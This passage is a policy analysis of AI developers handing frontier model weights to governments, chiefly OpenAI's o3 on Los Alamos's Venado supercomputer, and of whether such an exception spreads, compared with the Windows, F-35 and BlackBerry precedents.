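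One term in the OpenAI amendment bears on custody of the weights. OpenAI will embed engineers in the military to help government employees set up and use its system, and these engineers may work at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations. If OpenAI cannot reach the network from outside, they are its only direct contact with the model. Some of them might administer the model, in which case OpenAI's own employees could copy the file or switch the model off, and the company would have given up less control than it did at Los Alamos. The engineers might equally be there only to train users.

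Two other documents show the Pentagon asking OpenAI to minimise how often its model refuses military requests. The Pentagon and OpenAI said that these were drafts, released to The Intercept by mistake, and that the final contract has no such provision. Even as drafts, they weakly suggest that officials did not expect to alter the weights themselves, because an agency with a readable copy and the necessary skills could train out the refusals without the developer's help. Officials may also have just found it easier to ask.

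### Testing, and later deliveries

Governments also test models for dangerous abilities before release. They can do most of this testing without holding the weights, because a tester sends prompts and studies the answers while the model stays on the developer's machines. The developer can switch off its filters for the tester. Some tests involve retraining a model or examining its internal workings, but the developer can run those itself or provide a narrow interface for them.

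Official descriptions of testing can be as vague as company announcements. Los Alamos National Laboratory said that OpenAI "provided AI models" for their joint study of whether AI helps novices carry out biological experiments, such as using bacteria to produce insulin. This was probably hosted access, since participants would have needed only a chat window, but the phrase could also describe a delivery of weights.

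In a letter to congressional leaders dated 26 May 2026, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that Los Alamos "remains the exception" in having had enough computing power ready before a frontier model became available. He was not counting deliveries of weights, but if few government sites had the chips to run such a model, few could have used its weights.

Lehane wanted Congress to change that. He called for capacity that is "dedicated, secure, refreshable, and available under government control". Some of this could be reserved space in a contractor's cloud. OpenAI could also deliver weights to any capacity the government administered itself, so the company appears to regard the Los Alamos delivery as something to repeat.

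Los Alamos is also preparing another supercomputer, Mission, for weapons work. It will replace the laboratory's Crossroads system in 2027 and run only classified work, according to the laboratory. Mission will also support "frontier-scale AI models", according to a June 2026 newsletter (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026). It is unclear whose models these will be. The laboratory could use models from OpenAI or another closed developer, use published weights, or train its own.

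The public may hear of other deliveries late or not at all, so the known cases are a minimum. Los Alamos and OpenAI announced their plan in advance, yet Vox's account of the handover appeared eleven months after it happened. An intelligence agency would have less reason to announce anything.

### How many are deliveries

The table sorts the known deployments by how much evidence there is about custody. Its one foreign case is the three Singaporean agencies that SC Media named among the early adopters of on-premises Gemini.

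| Deployment | Rung on the ladder | Documented | Inferred | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on Venado, from 2025 | Machines the customer owns | The laboratory runs o3 on its own supercomputer | Its administrators could copy the file | Encryption, updates and terms for deletion |
| OpenAI models in Microsoft's classified clouds, from 2024 | Classified cloud | Microsoft runs the clouds and offers the models there | Each cloud holds a copy of the weights | Whose instructions Microsoft follows in a conflict |
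| Claude through Palantir and Amazon, from 2024 | Classified cloud | Claude runs in Palantir's environment; Anthropic denies having remote access | Amazon, Palantir or both are custodians | Which of them can read the weights |
| OpenAI, Google and SpaceX models on Pentagon networks, from 2026 | Probably classified cloud | The companies have signed agreements | Any model in use has a copy inside the network | Which models, who administers them and on what terms |
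| Gemini at Singaporean agencies, from 2025 | Customer's premises | The agencies were early adopters | Google has probably sealed the weights | Which version they use and who operates it |

Only o3 at Los Alamos is clearly a delivery in the strict sense, which excludes contractors' classified clouds. Including those clouds adds OpenAI's models on Microsoft's and Claude on Amazon's, for a total of at least three. Google's and SpaceX's agreements with the Pentagon could bring it to five, and Singapore might add another.

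The definition also affects whether government or commercial deliveries came first. On the strict count, Google announced on-premises Gemini before the first known government delivery. If classified clouds count, Microsoft's GPT-4 service put governments almost a year ahead of that announcement. The argument that government deliveries opened the way for on-premises Gemini therefore depends on the classified clouds. They are a weak precedent for giving a customer a copy, because in Microsoft's case OpenAI already trusted the company running the machines with its weights.

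## What a government gains from holding its own copy

A government can already use a closed model inside its own network through a contractor's classified cloud, so anyone arguing for delivering the weights has to show what it gains by also running the machines itself. Developers can treat Los Alamos as a narrow exception if the gain comes from needs that only a nuclear weapons laboratory has, but if it comes from a general wish for control, a bank or an allied ministry could make the same argument.

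The national-security case starts from the government's dependence on AI companies. Aric Hagberg, who leads computational sciences at Los Alamos, told Vox that for the first time on a really big scale the laboratory was "not in a leadership role". Nguyen and Horowitz make the same point about the whole government in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, where Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, writes that the United States did not design this technology and cannot replicate it. Holding a copy is the closest such a customer can come to owning a frontier model. Government scientists can use the model on weapons data and keep using it if the supplier falls out with the government. They can ask about weaknesses in the arsenal without an outsider seeing the questions, and they can retrain the model on data that no company will ever hold. Los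 Alamos already had a suitable supercomputer, so it did not have to wait for somebody to build a cloud.

These four benefits are separate, and a government could get some of them in other ways. It could use a contractor's classified cloud or run an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer has published). It could also let the developer install a locked enclosure on a government site, with the developer's own security-cleared employees administering the machines. There is no clear public example of such an enclosure, but OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud deployment with similar staffing. OpenAI says that it runs the safety stack (the classifiers and monitoring around the model) and keeps cleared employees "in the loop".

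### Data that may not leave the network

The best argument for the Los Alamos delivery is that, in May 2025, it was probably the quickest way to use a frontier model on Restricted Data, the legal category that covers nuclear weapons design. On 30 June 2026, 13 months after o3 reached Los Alamos, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud environment, built with Amazon, that it called the first to receive "enterprise authorization" for Secret/Restricted Data. The weapons laboratories had a classified cloud before then. Sandia Lab News (2025) reported that a team had put Microsoft's Azure Secret cloud on their shared network to get around the limits of on-premises systems. But if NNSA is right that its environment was the first, Microsoft's service lacked the same authorization.

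That advantage has since shrunk. NNSA plans to use the new Amazon cloud for its first projects under the Genesis Mission, the government's AI-for-science programme. It has also awarded Amazon $10 million for a pilot that tests AI in a classified cloud, according to FedScoop. Some data will stay out of the cloud's reach. Los Alamos showed Vox's reporter a tape library of nuclear data so sensitive that the laboratory keeps it off any accessible network. A model on the laboratory's own machines is physically closer to those tapes, but Venado is on a network too, so delivering the weights doesn't obviously give the model access to that data.

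A model can also work with classified documents without any change to its weights. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes how agencies use retrieval, in which software searches a library of documents that the user is cleared to read and passes the relevant ones to the model along with the question. Retrieval works equally well in a cloud, in an enclosure or on Venado, so the need to read classified documents is not in itself a reason to hold the weights.

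### Continuity

A model on site keeps working when the link to a cloud region fails, but only for people on that site. Staff at Livermore and Sandia reach o3 over a network and would lose access if the link failed. Military units in the field have more to gain from a local copy, but OpenAI's Pentagon agreement rules that out for now by excluding "edge devices" (hardware in the field).

The other threat to continuity is that the supplier withdraws, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon offers some evidence about that risk. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude in its bombardment of Iran even though the defense secretary had banned it. The copy in the contractors' cloud evidently remained usable after relations soured. But the government was the one cutting ties, so the episode doesn't show what would have happened if Anthropic had tried to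 withdraw. According to AI News, the Pentagon told the court that it was working with cloud companies to make sure Anthropic's leadership could not change Claude unilaterally.

A classified cloud can protect the government against the developer. Delivering the weights adds protection against the cloud company. The Pentagon's own remedy for dependence is to have several suppliers. Its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said it would have been irresponsible to rely on one, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*. Switching takes work, since prompts and procedures that staff have tuned to one model may work badly with another, but the government would have to do much of that work anyway whenever it replaced an old copy.

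### Secrecy of the questions

A series of questions can reveal as much as a document. If a weapons designer keeps asking how one component corrodes, anyone reading the log learns that the laboratory is worried about that component.

If Anthropic's account of its own position is accurate, a classified cloud already hides the questions government users ask a model from its developer. Delivering the weights also hides them from the cloud company's administrators. But those administrators hold security clearances, and a contractor runs Los Alamos, so the government is exchanging one group of cleared contractor staff for another. That is a modest gain if the second group is smaller or better vetted.

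An enclosure gives a government less secrecy than either. OpenAI says its Pentagon deployment lets it "independently verify" that the military respects its limits on use, which would be hard to do without seeing some of what people ask. Even the Los Alamos arrangement isn't completely private, because OpenAI promised that its cleared researchers would review use cases. The wider plan covered about 15,000 scientists, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*, so the reviewers more likely look at types of project than at individual prompts.

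### Freedom to test and adapt

Most testing only requires sending prompts to the model. An agency can run its own secret test questions on a model in a classified cloud, and according to Axios, Anthropic says the Pentagon can test Claude before deploying it. With readable weights, an agency can also study the model's internal workings and retrain it.

The laboratories seem to want this. In a request to industry with a deadline of January 2026, NNSA asked for ideas on classified AI development, preparing training data and "AI Model Development and Enhancement". It also has training data that no developer has, the records of the more than 1,000 nuclear tests the United States carried out between 1945 and 1992.

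With readable weights, the Pentagon would also not need to negotiate over refusals, as it did in the disputed OpenAI contract document. OpenAI says it rejected the document's wording on refusals. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a government lawyer first confirmed the document as the signed version, then told The Intercept hours later to disregard the confirmation.

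Intelligence agencies and the military give people access only to the secrets they need to know, but a model retrained on secrets may repeat any of them to anyone who asks the right question. "Feed it enough, it knows too much," the former CIA analyst Emily Harding told German. An agency might have to keep a separate retrained copy for each group of users, and each copy would take up scarce chips. Retraining a reasoning model well also depends on methods that don't come with the weights. There is no public sign that Los Alamos has retrained o3, or that its agreement with OpenAI allows it.

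A government doesn't have to ask the developer's permission to use an open-weight model. Argonne, another national laboratory, runs Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models on its own computers for researchers at several sites, including Los Alamos and Livermore (Jamison, 2026, *Argonne Unveils AI Inference Service for Research Community*). The usual drawback is that open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones.

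The table shows what a delivery adds in each case. It assumes that the government can read the delivered weights.

| Benefit | Added over a classified cloud | Added over a developer-run enclosure | Added over an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use on classified data | A lot in 2025; little now, except for data the cloud may not hold | Little, once the site has approved the enclosure | A more capable model, while the copy is recent |
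| Continuity | Protection if the link fails or the cloud company withdraws | Protection if the developer withdraws its staff | Nothing |
| Secrecy of questions | Hides them from the cloud company's cleared staff | Hides them from the developer's cleared staff | Nothing |
| Testing and adaptation | Retraining and internal study, if the contract allows them | The same | A better model to start from |

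Only the last of these benefits requires weights that the customer can read. A sealed copy on the government's own machines could provide the other three, as long as it could run without regular permission from the developer. OpenAI could therefore have satisfied most of the national-security reasons for delivering the weights without breaking the rule against readable copies, if sealing works on a machine like Venado.

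### What the laboratories report

The evidence that o3 has been useful at Los Alamos consists of testimony. Gary Grider, the laboratory's director for high-performance computing, told Vox that demand was immediately overwhelming and that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it." Grider is well placed to know how heavily people use the machine, but heavy use doesn't establish that the science has improved.

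Other statements are weaker evidence. Los Alamos National Laboratory said in August 2025 that the national laboratories regularly used OpenAI's models for "hundreds of applications", which presumably include uses of hosted models. In the same announcement, OpenAI's chief product officer said that AI could turn years of work into months, but this is a forecast from the company selling the models. The intended uses at Los Alamos include studying how plutonium ages and guarding against biological threats. Mike Lang, who directs its National Security AI Office, also hopes for explosives that are less likely to go off when dropped, but he did not claim a result.

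The closest thing to a reported result is Aires Tide, an experimental flight test vehicle. NNSA (2026) said the vehicle went from design to flight testing on a "sharply compressed timeline" and at lower cost. NNSA credited AI together with supercomputing and 3D printing, so outsiders cannot tell how much AI contributed, and it did not link the vehicle to o3. No laboratory appears to have published a measurement of what o3 added, such as a comparison of how long scientists took on similar tasks with and without it.

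The US military can use closed models widely without holding the weights itself, by using models that contractors host. US forces used Claude through Palantir in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Scientific American cites. Officials say GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot service for unclassified work, has attracted more than a million users, though the defense secretary had told every member of the department to log in. These reports don't show that AI made an operation more successful.

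### What the copy costs its user

A delivered copy soon becomes outdated. Los Alamos announced in August 2025 that it was running OpenAI's "latest o3 reasoning model", three weeks after OpenAI had released GPT-5. According to OpenAI's announcements, GPT-5.2 followed in December, GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI therefore released at least four newer models in the 16 months after the delivery, or about one every four months. At that rate, a laboratory that replaced its copy once a year would be two or three releases behind by the end of each year.

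Classified clouds also used to get new models late. Microsoft put GPT-4 into one 14 months after the model's release. The gap for GPT-5.2 was about a month, though agencies may have had to wait longer for approval to use it. A contractor can serve many agencies by carrying one new file across the air gap, whereas Los Alamos has to arrange each transfer itself and then check that the new model works with its software.

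The loss of capability also undermines the case for delivered weights over an open-weight model. o3 was preferable because it was better than anything a government could download. By October 2026 that is probably no longer true, and an open-weight model comes without a supplier's conditions. The one scientific advantage of a fixed copy, that researchers can repeat an old analysis on exactly the same model, is also available with an open-weight model.

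Computing power is the other limit. Three laboratories share Venado. A new machine, Mission, is not due until 2027, and a second, Vision, which is for less sensitive science, should be fully deployed in 2028, according to *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Bennet, 2026). Both will use NVIDIA's new Vera Rubin platform. The weapons laboratories also need chips for physics simulations, which demand very precise arithmetic. Reuters' *As chip industry chases AI, US national labs look to newcomers* (2026) reports that by some measures NVIDIA's Rubin chips are worse at this than earlier ones. NVIDIA says it still aims to serve both AI and simulation, but a laboratory that buys machines to run delivered models may give up some of the simulation capability it needs.

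Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, has argued against isolated systems. He said at an Amazon event that agencies that set up silos fall behind industry, that cloud services keep pace, and that "the same has to be true for AI", according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. Two weeks later his agency announced the details of Mission and Vision, so he evidently wants laboratory-owned machines as well. But his argument about speed is a reason not to rely on a copy that the laboratory seldom replaces.

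### Whether anyone can check the benefits

Critics can fairly object that the people who vouch for these benefits are the ones who use or sell the models, and that secrecy keeps everyone else from checking. Los Alamos did not let Vox's reporter put questions to o3. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, criticized the risk forecasts that AI companies supply to the Pentagon, telling The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. They have the same conflict when they report on the benefits.

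Secrecy explains only part of the gap in the evidence. Congressional staff and inspectors with clearances could compare projects that used o3 with similar ones that did not. The laboratories could publish results from unclassified tasks, or an overall figure for hours saved, without revealing anything about weapons. They may have done such studies privately, but until they publish results, outsiders have good evidence that scientists want the model and very little evidence of what it has achieved.

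Defenders reply that waiting for proof is risky if rivals adopt the technology first. OpenAI gave this as a reason for its Pentagon agreement, citing adversaries that are integrating AI into their own systems. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper published by OpenAI, describes a hypothetical scenario in which AI speeds up research on undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040, an opponent might then be able to find submarines that the United States had designed to stay hidden for decades. The paper also says, however, that AI has not yet qualitatively changed the foundations of national power.

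The worry about rivals is a reasonable argument for using capable models, but it has little bearing on who should hold the weights. It supported a delivery in 2025 because the weapons laboratories probably had no quicker way to use a frontier model on their most sensitive data. They now have a cloud authorized for much of that data, so the same worry is a reason to choose whichever arrangement gets new models to scientists soonest. A government-held copy is unlikely to do that if it takes a year or more to be replaced.

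## Whether one exception leads to others

The copy of o3 at Los Alamos affects other customers only if it changes what they ask for or what developers agree to. The argument that it does has five premises:

1. A developer gave a government something that it normally refuses to give customers.
2. Other customers learned of this and think their own case is similar enough for it to matter.
3. Because of the delivery, some customers ask for weights who otherwise would not have, or ask more insistently.
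4. Because of the delivery, developers find it harder to refuse.
5. As a result, some customer receives weights that it would not otherwise have received.

The third and fourth premises don't both have to be true. A developer might agree, because of Los Alamos, to a request that a bank was going to make anyway, or Los Alamos might be the only reason a bank asks a developer that was always willing.

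The first premise is true of the laboratory if its administrators can read the file, which they probably can. It is much weaker for the classified clouds, where the weights stayed with companies that already hosted the models commercially. The second premise is partly true. OpenAI and the laboratory announced their plan, so anyone could learn of it. An allied country's weapons laboratory would see a close resemblance to its own situation, but a bank may not.

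The last premise is the hardest to test, because testing it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the standard work on arguments of this kind, the American law professor Eugene Volokh (2003) defines a slippery slope as any situation where one decision materially raises the probability that others will make a second decision, which the supporters of the first may oppose. He had wanted to include case studies but found it "generally very hard to tell" whether one legal change had caused another. History can still show whether later requesters cited the first concession, and whether they had other means of getting what they wanted.

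Volokh's definition also changes what a developer should worry about. A weapons laboratory is easy to distinguish from a bank, but people who make later decisions, including the developer's future managers, its rivals and governments, may draw the line somewhere else.

### Five routes from one delivery to the next

A delivery can make another more likely just by showing that it can be done. Volokh describes a similar effect in politics, where voters gain confidence in a bigger version of a policy once officials have got a modest one working. Google had already announced on-premises Gemini, so the Los Alamos delivery added less proof than it otherwise would have. The delivery did show customers that OpenAI would agree to one, apparently without sealing the weights.

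Customers can also claim equal treatment. Volokh uses an invented example to show how such a claim can succeed even when most people see a real difference between two cases. A state funds only public schools, and any change needs 55% support. A plan to help parents pay for any private school, religious or secular, would get 50% and fail. A plan limited to secular private schools gets 60% and passes. Then 60% support adding religious schools, because some people who opposed all private school funding think discriminating against religion is worse. The voters who wanted only the secular plan end up with the result they like least. Similarly, an executive at an AI developer might oppose every delivery but still feel that the company cannot decently refuse one ally after serving another.

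Tools and procedures from one delivery can make the next one cheaper. Volokh imagines a city considering cameras on its street lamps. Only 42% of voters would back cameras with face recognition from the start, but 56% would back plain cameras, and once the city has paid for those, 60% would add face recognition. What can be reused after a delivery of weights includes serving software adapted to the customer's chips, a contract, staff with clearances and a safe way to move the file.

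How much of this work carries over depends on who asks next. OpenAI's experience with Venado would help it serve another laboratory with similar chips, but a bank would have little need for armed couriers. Google designed its certified server, which has sealed compartments, for repeated installation. Commercial products like this have probably done more than the work at Los Alamos to make the next on-premises installation easier, but only for delivering a sealed copy, not a readable one.

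Competition could push developers to give customers weights even without a government precedent. If OpenAI turns down a customer that Mistral will serve, OpenAI loses the sale and the customer still gets a model on its own machines. A government delivery could strengthen the customer's bargaining position by making it more believable that some developer will agree. But customers could threaten to turn to Mistral or an open-weight model before o3 reached Los Alamos.

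Finally, delivering weights to a government can change what people think is acceptable. Volokh calls one version of this the "is-ought heuristic," in which people who lack time to study a question take the fact that something is allowed as evidence that it is right. He expects this most where people have no strong feelings, the subject is complicated and they trust the institution that decided. Custody of model weights fits all three conditions fairly well, at least for people who trust the national laboratories on security.

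The effect depends on the reason people see behind the first decision. Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, point out that actions in law, ethics and public policy usually require a justification. Volokh adds that people may later remember a broader justification than the original one. A city that installs red-light cameras may have accepted only that police can photograph offenders, but some residents will conclude that police can record everything in public.

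People could infer several reasons for delivering model weights to Los Alamos. The narrowest is that a weapons laboratory had secret data, a suitable supercomputer and no authorised cloud. A broader one is that a developer may deliver weights to any site that is secure enough. The broadest is that customers with sensitive data shouldn't have to depend on somebody else's machines, and many hospitals and banks could make the same argument.

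### A threshold model

These routes affect some customers more than others, and a small difference between customers can decide whether deliveries spread. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) shows why, using the example of a crowd that might riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins in. If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the first person starts rioting, the second joins, and eventually everyone riots. If the person with threshold 1 has threshold 2 instead, only the first person riots.

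The same reasoning applies to customers who want weights. Suppose there are five, and each presses its request once a certain number of others, its threshold, have received a copy. Suppose also that developers grant every request a customer presses. The table shows what happens in two groups that differ only in the third customer's threshold.

| Round | Copies delivered if thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Copies delivered if thresholds are 0, 1, 3, 3, 4 |
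|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2, because nobody left will ask |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 |

Granovetter's general rule is *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)], where *r*(*t*) is the number of customers served by round *t* and *F*(*r*) is the number with thresholds of *r* or less. The process stops when *F*(*r*) equals *r*. After two deliveries, three customers in the first group have thresholds of 2 or less, so a third customer asks. In the second group, only two customers have thresholds that low, and both already have copies, so the process stops.

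Granovetter warns against inferring what individuals want from what the group does. In the second group, three of the five customers never press their requests, though all three would have after one more delivery. A year in which no other customer pressed for weights after the delivery to Los Alamos would therefore be poor evidence that other customers don't want them.

In the same model, a clear rule can protect a developer from further requests. Suppose the customer with threshold 0 is the developer's own government, and everyone else accepts the rule "only our own government, only for classified work". The other customers then count only deliveries that break the rule. The government's copy doesn't break it, so the count stays at zero and even the customer with threshold 1 never asks for the weights.

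One delivery outside the line can restart the process, and how far the process goes depends on who receives the weights. In the first group, suppose the developer makes an unplanned sale to the customer with threshold 4. The count is now one, so the customer with threshold 1 asks, then the customers with thresholds 2 and 3, and all five end up with copies. If the developer had sold to the customer with threshold 1 instead, the process would have stopped there, because the count would be one and the next customer needs two. A sale to a cautious customer is more dangerous because the eager customers still don't have copies and can now cite a precedent.

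The model leaves out developers' ability to refuse. In the first group, a firm refusal to the second customer keeps the number of deliveries at one and ends the process, unless a rival developer agrees to deliver. The model also treats every delivery alike, though a ministry will care more about another ministry's copy than about a factory's. Finally, it holds thresholds fixed, though they would fall if people came to see such deliveries as more acceptable.

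### Windows source code

Microsoft's sharing of Windows source code is the most obvious case of access spreading between governments. In 2002, Bill Gates described the code as the company's most critical intellectual property, according to Information Age. On 14 January 2003, Microsoft (2003) announced a free programme under which national governments could review it. NATO and Atlas, a body acting for a Russian government agency, had already signed, and the company was talking to more than 20 countries. This wasn't quite the first concession, since the programme extended an earlier one that let government organisations read Windows code, according to Directions on Microsoft's *Government Access to Source Code Expanded* (2003).

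Other governments soon joined. Britain signed on 31 January, as Microsoft (2003) announced from London, and China became the fourth signatory on 28 February, according to Microsoft. By September 2004 there were about 30 signatories, and Microsoft had added the source code of Office, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Government Source Code Review Program Expanded to Office* (2004). Access also spread within China, where seven partners of the Chinese signatory could now use the code through its laboratory, according to Microsoft's *China Information Technology Security Certification Center Source Code Review Lab Opened* (2003).

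Precedent probably explains little of this growth, because Microsoft planned from the start to offer access widely. Bekker (2003) reported in *Microsoft Opens Source Code to Some Governments* that the offer covered a third of the world's governments. Later signatories did not need to cite Russia's agreement, and none seems to have done so publicly.

Competition from open-source software is a stronger explanation. Bekker wrote that many observers saw the programme as an attempt to slow the move to such software, and governments were already adopting Linux, an operating system whose code anyone can read. The director of Atlas said that the lack of source code had "limited the desire" of Russian authorities to use Microsoft's products.

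Microsoft limited who could join the programme, and those limits have lasted. It excluded countries under US trade embargoes, as Route Fifty's *Microsoft to let national governments review source code* (2003) noted, and directed local and state governments elsewhere. More than 20 years later, Microsoft's *Program Overview* still limited the programme to national governments and recognised international organisations. Even so, membership has grown to more than 40 countries and organisations, represented by over 100 agencies, according to Microsoft's *Government Security Program*. The limits may have lasted partly because Microsoft offered alternatives to those outside the programme, including other source-licensing programmes and a separate security programme for businesses.

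Reading Windows code is very different from holding model weights, because every Windows customer already had a working copy of the program and the agreements let governments inspect how it worked. Microsoft now shows the code in read-only form through a secure website or at supervised centres. Directions on Microsoft reported that in 2003 governments could also modify its security features. The closest equivalent for AI is to let a government study a model on the developer's machines.

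Microsoft can also reduce what it shares. Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the company cut back the advance warnings of software flaws that Chinese companies received under a different programme, after investigating whether a leak had led to a series of hacks. A developer cannot cut back a customer's access in this way once the customer has a readable copy of a model.

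### F-35 source code

The F-35 fighter is the best example of a refusal that held. Eight countries helped the United States pay for its development, and Britain wanted to maintain and upgrade its aircraft without American involvement. It threatened to cancel plans to buy up to 138 of them if it could not (Wolf, *US to withhold F-35 fighter software codes*, 2009). The two governments reportedly reached an agreement in August 2006 (Defense Industry Daily, *F-35 JSF Program*).

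In November 2009, Jon Schreiber, who ran the programme's international affairs at the Pentagon, told Reuters that no partner, including Britain, would get the source code. The United States would instead set up a facility to develop the software and send out upgrades. Israel, which was not one of the eight partners, had also asked for the code. StrategyPage's *F-35 Tries To Keep Its Secrets* (2009) reported that Britain and Israel had both threatened to pull out but were expected to buy the aircraft anyway.

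Britain may have received much of what it needed without the code. Reuters' *UK confident U.S. will hand over F-35 fighter codes* reported that the Ministry of Defence was confident it would continue to get the "data needed" for operational sovereignty under the 2006 agreements. Despite the headline, the ministry referred to data, which need not mean source code. No other partner appears to have publicly cited Britain's agreement as a reason to get one of its own. The evidence for the refusal dates from 2009, and individual partners may have obtained more since.

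The line the Pentagon drew is close to "only our own government". The United States kept the code, and having it did not oblige the country to share it with anyone else. But the government drew that line itself, and it had military secrets to protect. An AI developer that drew the same line would turn down revenue each time it enforced it. The US government also did not automatically get everything from the manufacturer. Ten years later, it was still arguing with Lockheed Martin over the rights to nine algorithms it wanted for a simulator, as Host (2019) reported for Jane's.

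F-35 source code differs from weights in that partners could fly the aircraft without it, using software they could run but not easily change. On-premises Gemini is similar, since customers can use the model but supposedly cannot read or retrain it. The F-35 case therefore suggests that customers who want a readable copy may settle for a sealed one with regular updates, especially if no supplier offers anything better.

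### BlackBerry messages

In the BlackBerry dispute of 2010, a government explicitly demanded what it believed another government already had. Research In Motion, the Canadian company that made the phones, routed messages through a few secure centres around the world. Schneier, in *UAE to Ban BlackBerrys*, quotes a news report saying that most governments could not easily access the data on their own.

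India wanted oversight of BlackBerry's service and alleged that terrorists had used the phones to plan the 2008 Mumbai attacks. Knowledge at Wharton's *Getting the Message* suggested that the Gulf states were probably following India's lead. In July 2010 the United Arab Emirates called the phones a potential national security threat because their users' data was stored abroad (Schreck, 2010, *UAE says BlackBerry is potential security threat*). The UAE then said it would suspend several BlackBerry services from 11 October.

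The US State Department called that a "dangerous precedent". In The National's *US BlackBerry comments 'disappointing'*, the UAE's ambassador replied that his country wanted the same compliance that BlackBerry "grants the US and other governments and nothing more". Emirati officials also claimed that the American, Russian and Chinese governments could already read customers' emails, which RIM denied.

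On 8 October the UAE dropped the ban. It was the third country to threaten a ban and then reach terms with RIM, after Saudi Arabia and India, according to eWeek's *RIM Wins Another Round in BlackBerry Encryption Ban Talks*. Indonesia and Lebanon were still considering restrictions. The UAE's regulator declared that the service now complied with its rules, but the terms were undisclosed, Digital Trends reported. Schreck and Kinetz report in *RIM in Talks with India Over Access to Blackberry Emails* that Arvind Ganesan of Human Rights Watch urged RIM to be clearer about what access it had agreed to. Without knowing the terms, outsiders cannot tell whether the three governments got the same deal or whether any of them could read corporate customers' encrypted messages.

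Secrecy made the appeal to precedent harder to answer. RIM could deny that it had given the United States special access, but it didn't publish its agreements, so other governments could keep believing that it had. OpenAI may face the same problem over Los Alamos. An ally could assume that the laboratory has an unsealed copy that it is allowed to retrain and keep indefinitely, and could ask for the same. If the real terms are stricter, OpenAI would have to reveal them to prove it.

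The demands on RIM also differ from a request for weights because the governments wanted to see their residents' messages, which RIM could arrange separately in each country without giving anyone its product. As regulators, the governments could also shut down the service. The UAE's ban would have affected about 500,000 customers, according to eWeek's *BlackBerry Ban Averted as RIM, UAE Strike Deal on Encryption*. A government could put similar pressure on an AI developer by threatening to close its market, whereas a bank could only take its business elsewhere.

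### When an exception strengthens a rule

Some people would say that giving weights to Los Alamos could make it easier to refuse everyone else. A developer may abandon a rule with no exceptions the first time a powerful customer insists, but it can keep a rule that allows one well-justified exception. The developer can then tell a bank that the bank doesn't qualify because it has no nuclear weapons mission and no data that the law keeps out of ordinary clouds.

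Volokh supports part of this argument. He thinks firm limits can make a first step safer, because people who like a modest measure often oppose it only for fear of what will follow. Some gun owners might accept a gun register if a constitutional right ruled out confiscation. An enforceable ban on delivering weights to companies could similarly reassure people who accept delivery to Los Alamos but worry about delivery to banks. Volokh also recognises that refusing the first step can provoke a reaction that leads to the result its opponents fear.

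Research on international norms supports the idea too, with conditions. Whether a norm survives a violation depends largely on how the violator explains it and how others respond. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice reasoned that a state that breaks a rule but defends itself by appealing to an exception within the rule confirms the rule. The political scientists Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann argue that disputes over whether a norm is valid damage it more than disputes over how it applies.

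Syria's use of chemical weapons shows both the strength and the limits of this view. After the sarin attack near Damascus in 2013, the Syrian government denied responsibility and joined the treaty that bans such weapons. It did not claim a right to use them, so the ban kept its authority in what governments said. But the ban did not control what Syria did, and international investigators blamed the government for another sarin attack in 2017.

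By this test, the Los Alamos delivery has done little to strengthen a rule. OpenAI presented the deal as a contribution to American leadership in AI. It didn't argue against developers keeping their weights, but it also didn't say that it normally refuses to deliver them or explain why it was making an exception. As a result, other customers have no official explanation of why Los Alamos qualified and they don't.

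OpenAI could still announce a rule such as "only our own government, only for classified work". This would exclude a bank on both counts. An allied defence ministry also does classified work, so only its nationality would exclude it, and it could fairly ask why nationality matters among countries that share military secrets. A US defence contractor could argue that it does classified work for the US government. Who could receive weights would also depend on the developer's home country. If Mistral, a French company, adopted the same rule, it could deliver weights to the French government but not to Los Alamos.

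An announcement might not bind the people who make the next decision. Volokh notes that a judge who writes that a ruling should not be extended may have little influence on later judges who disagree. A developer's future managers could be even less constrained, since they don't have to follow precedent or explain their decisions. A contract, a law or a published commitment with penalties would be harder to set aside than an announcement.

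### Which requests spread and which were held

The table compares the conditions in the three older cases.

| | Windows source code | F-35 source code | BlackBerry messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could say yes | Microsoft | The US government | RIM |
| What a disappointed government could do | Move to Linux | Buy a different fighter | Ban the service |
| Earlier concession to a comparable government | Yes, announced publicly | Britain's 2006 agreement, on uncertain terms | Claimed by the UAE, denied by RIM |
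| Substitute for full access | Reviewing the code under licence | Upgrades from a US facility | Unknown |
| Result | Spread to more than 40 countries and organisations | Refused to all partners in 2009 | Agreements with at least three governments, on undisclosed terms |

The three cases differ in too many ways to isolate a single cause, but the results follow bargaining power more closely than precedent. Governments got something from Microsoft and RIM, which stood to lose customers if they refused. Britain and Israel also threatened to walk away, but buying a different fighter would have been a major sacrifice, and the Pentagon evidently didn't believe they would do it. Only the UAE clearly argued from precedent, and it was also threatening a ban. So the cases offer some support for the premise that a concession prompts others to ask, but very little for the premise that it makes refusal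 harder when the requester has no other leverage.

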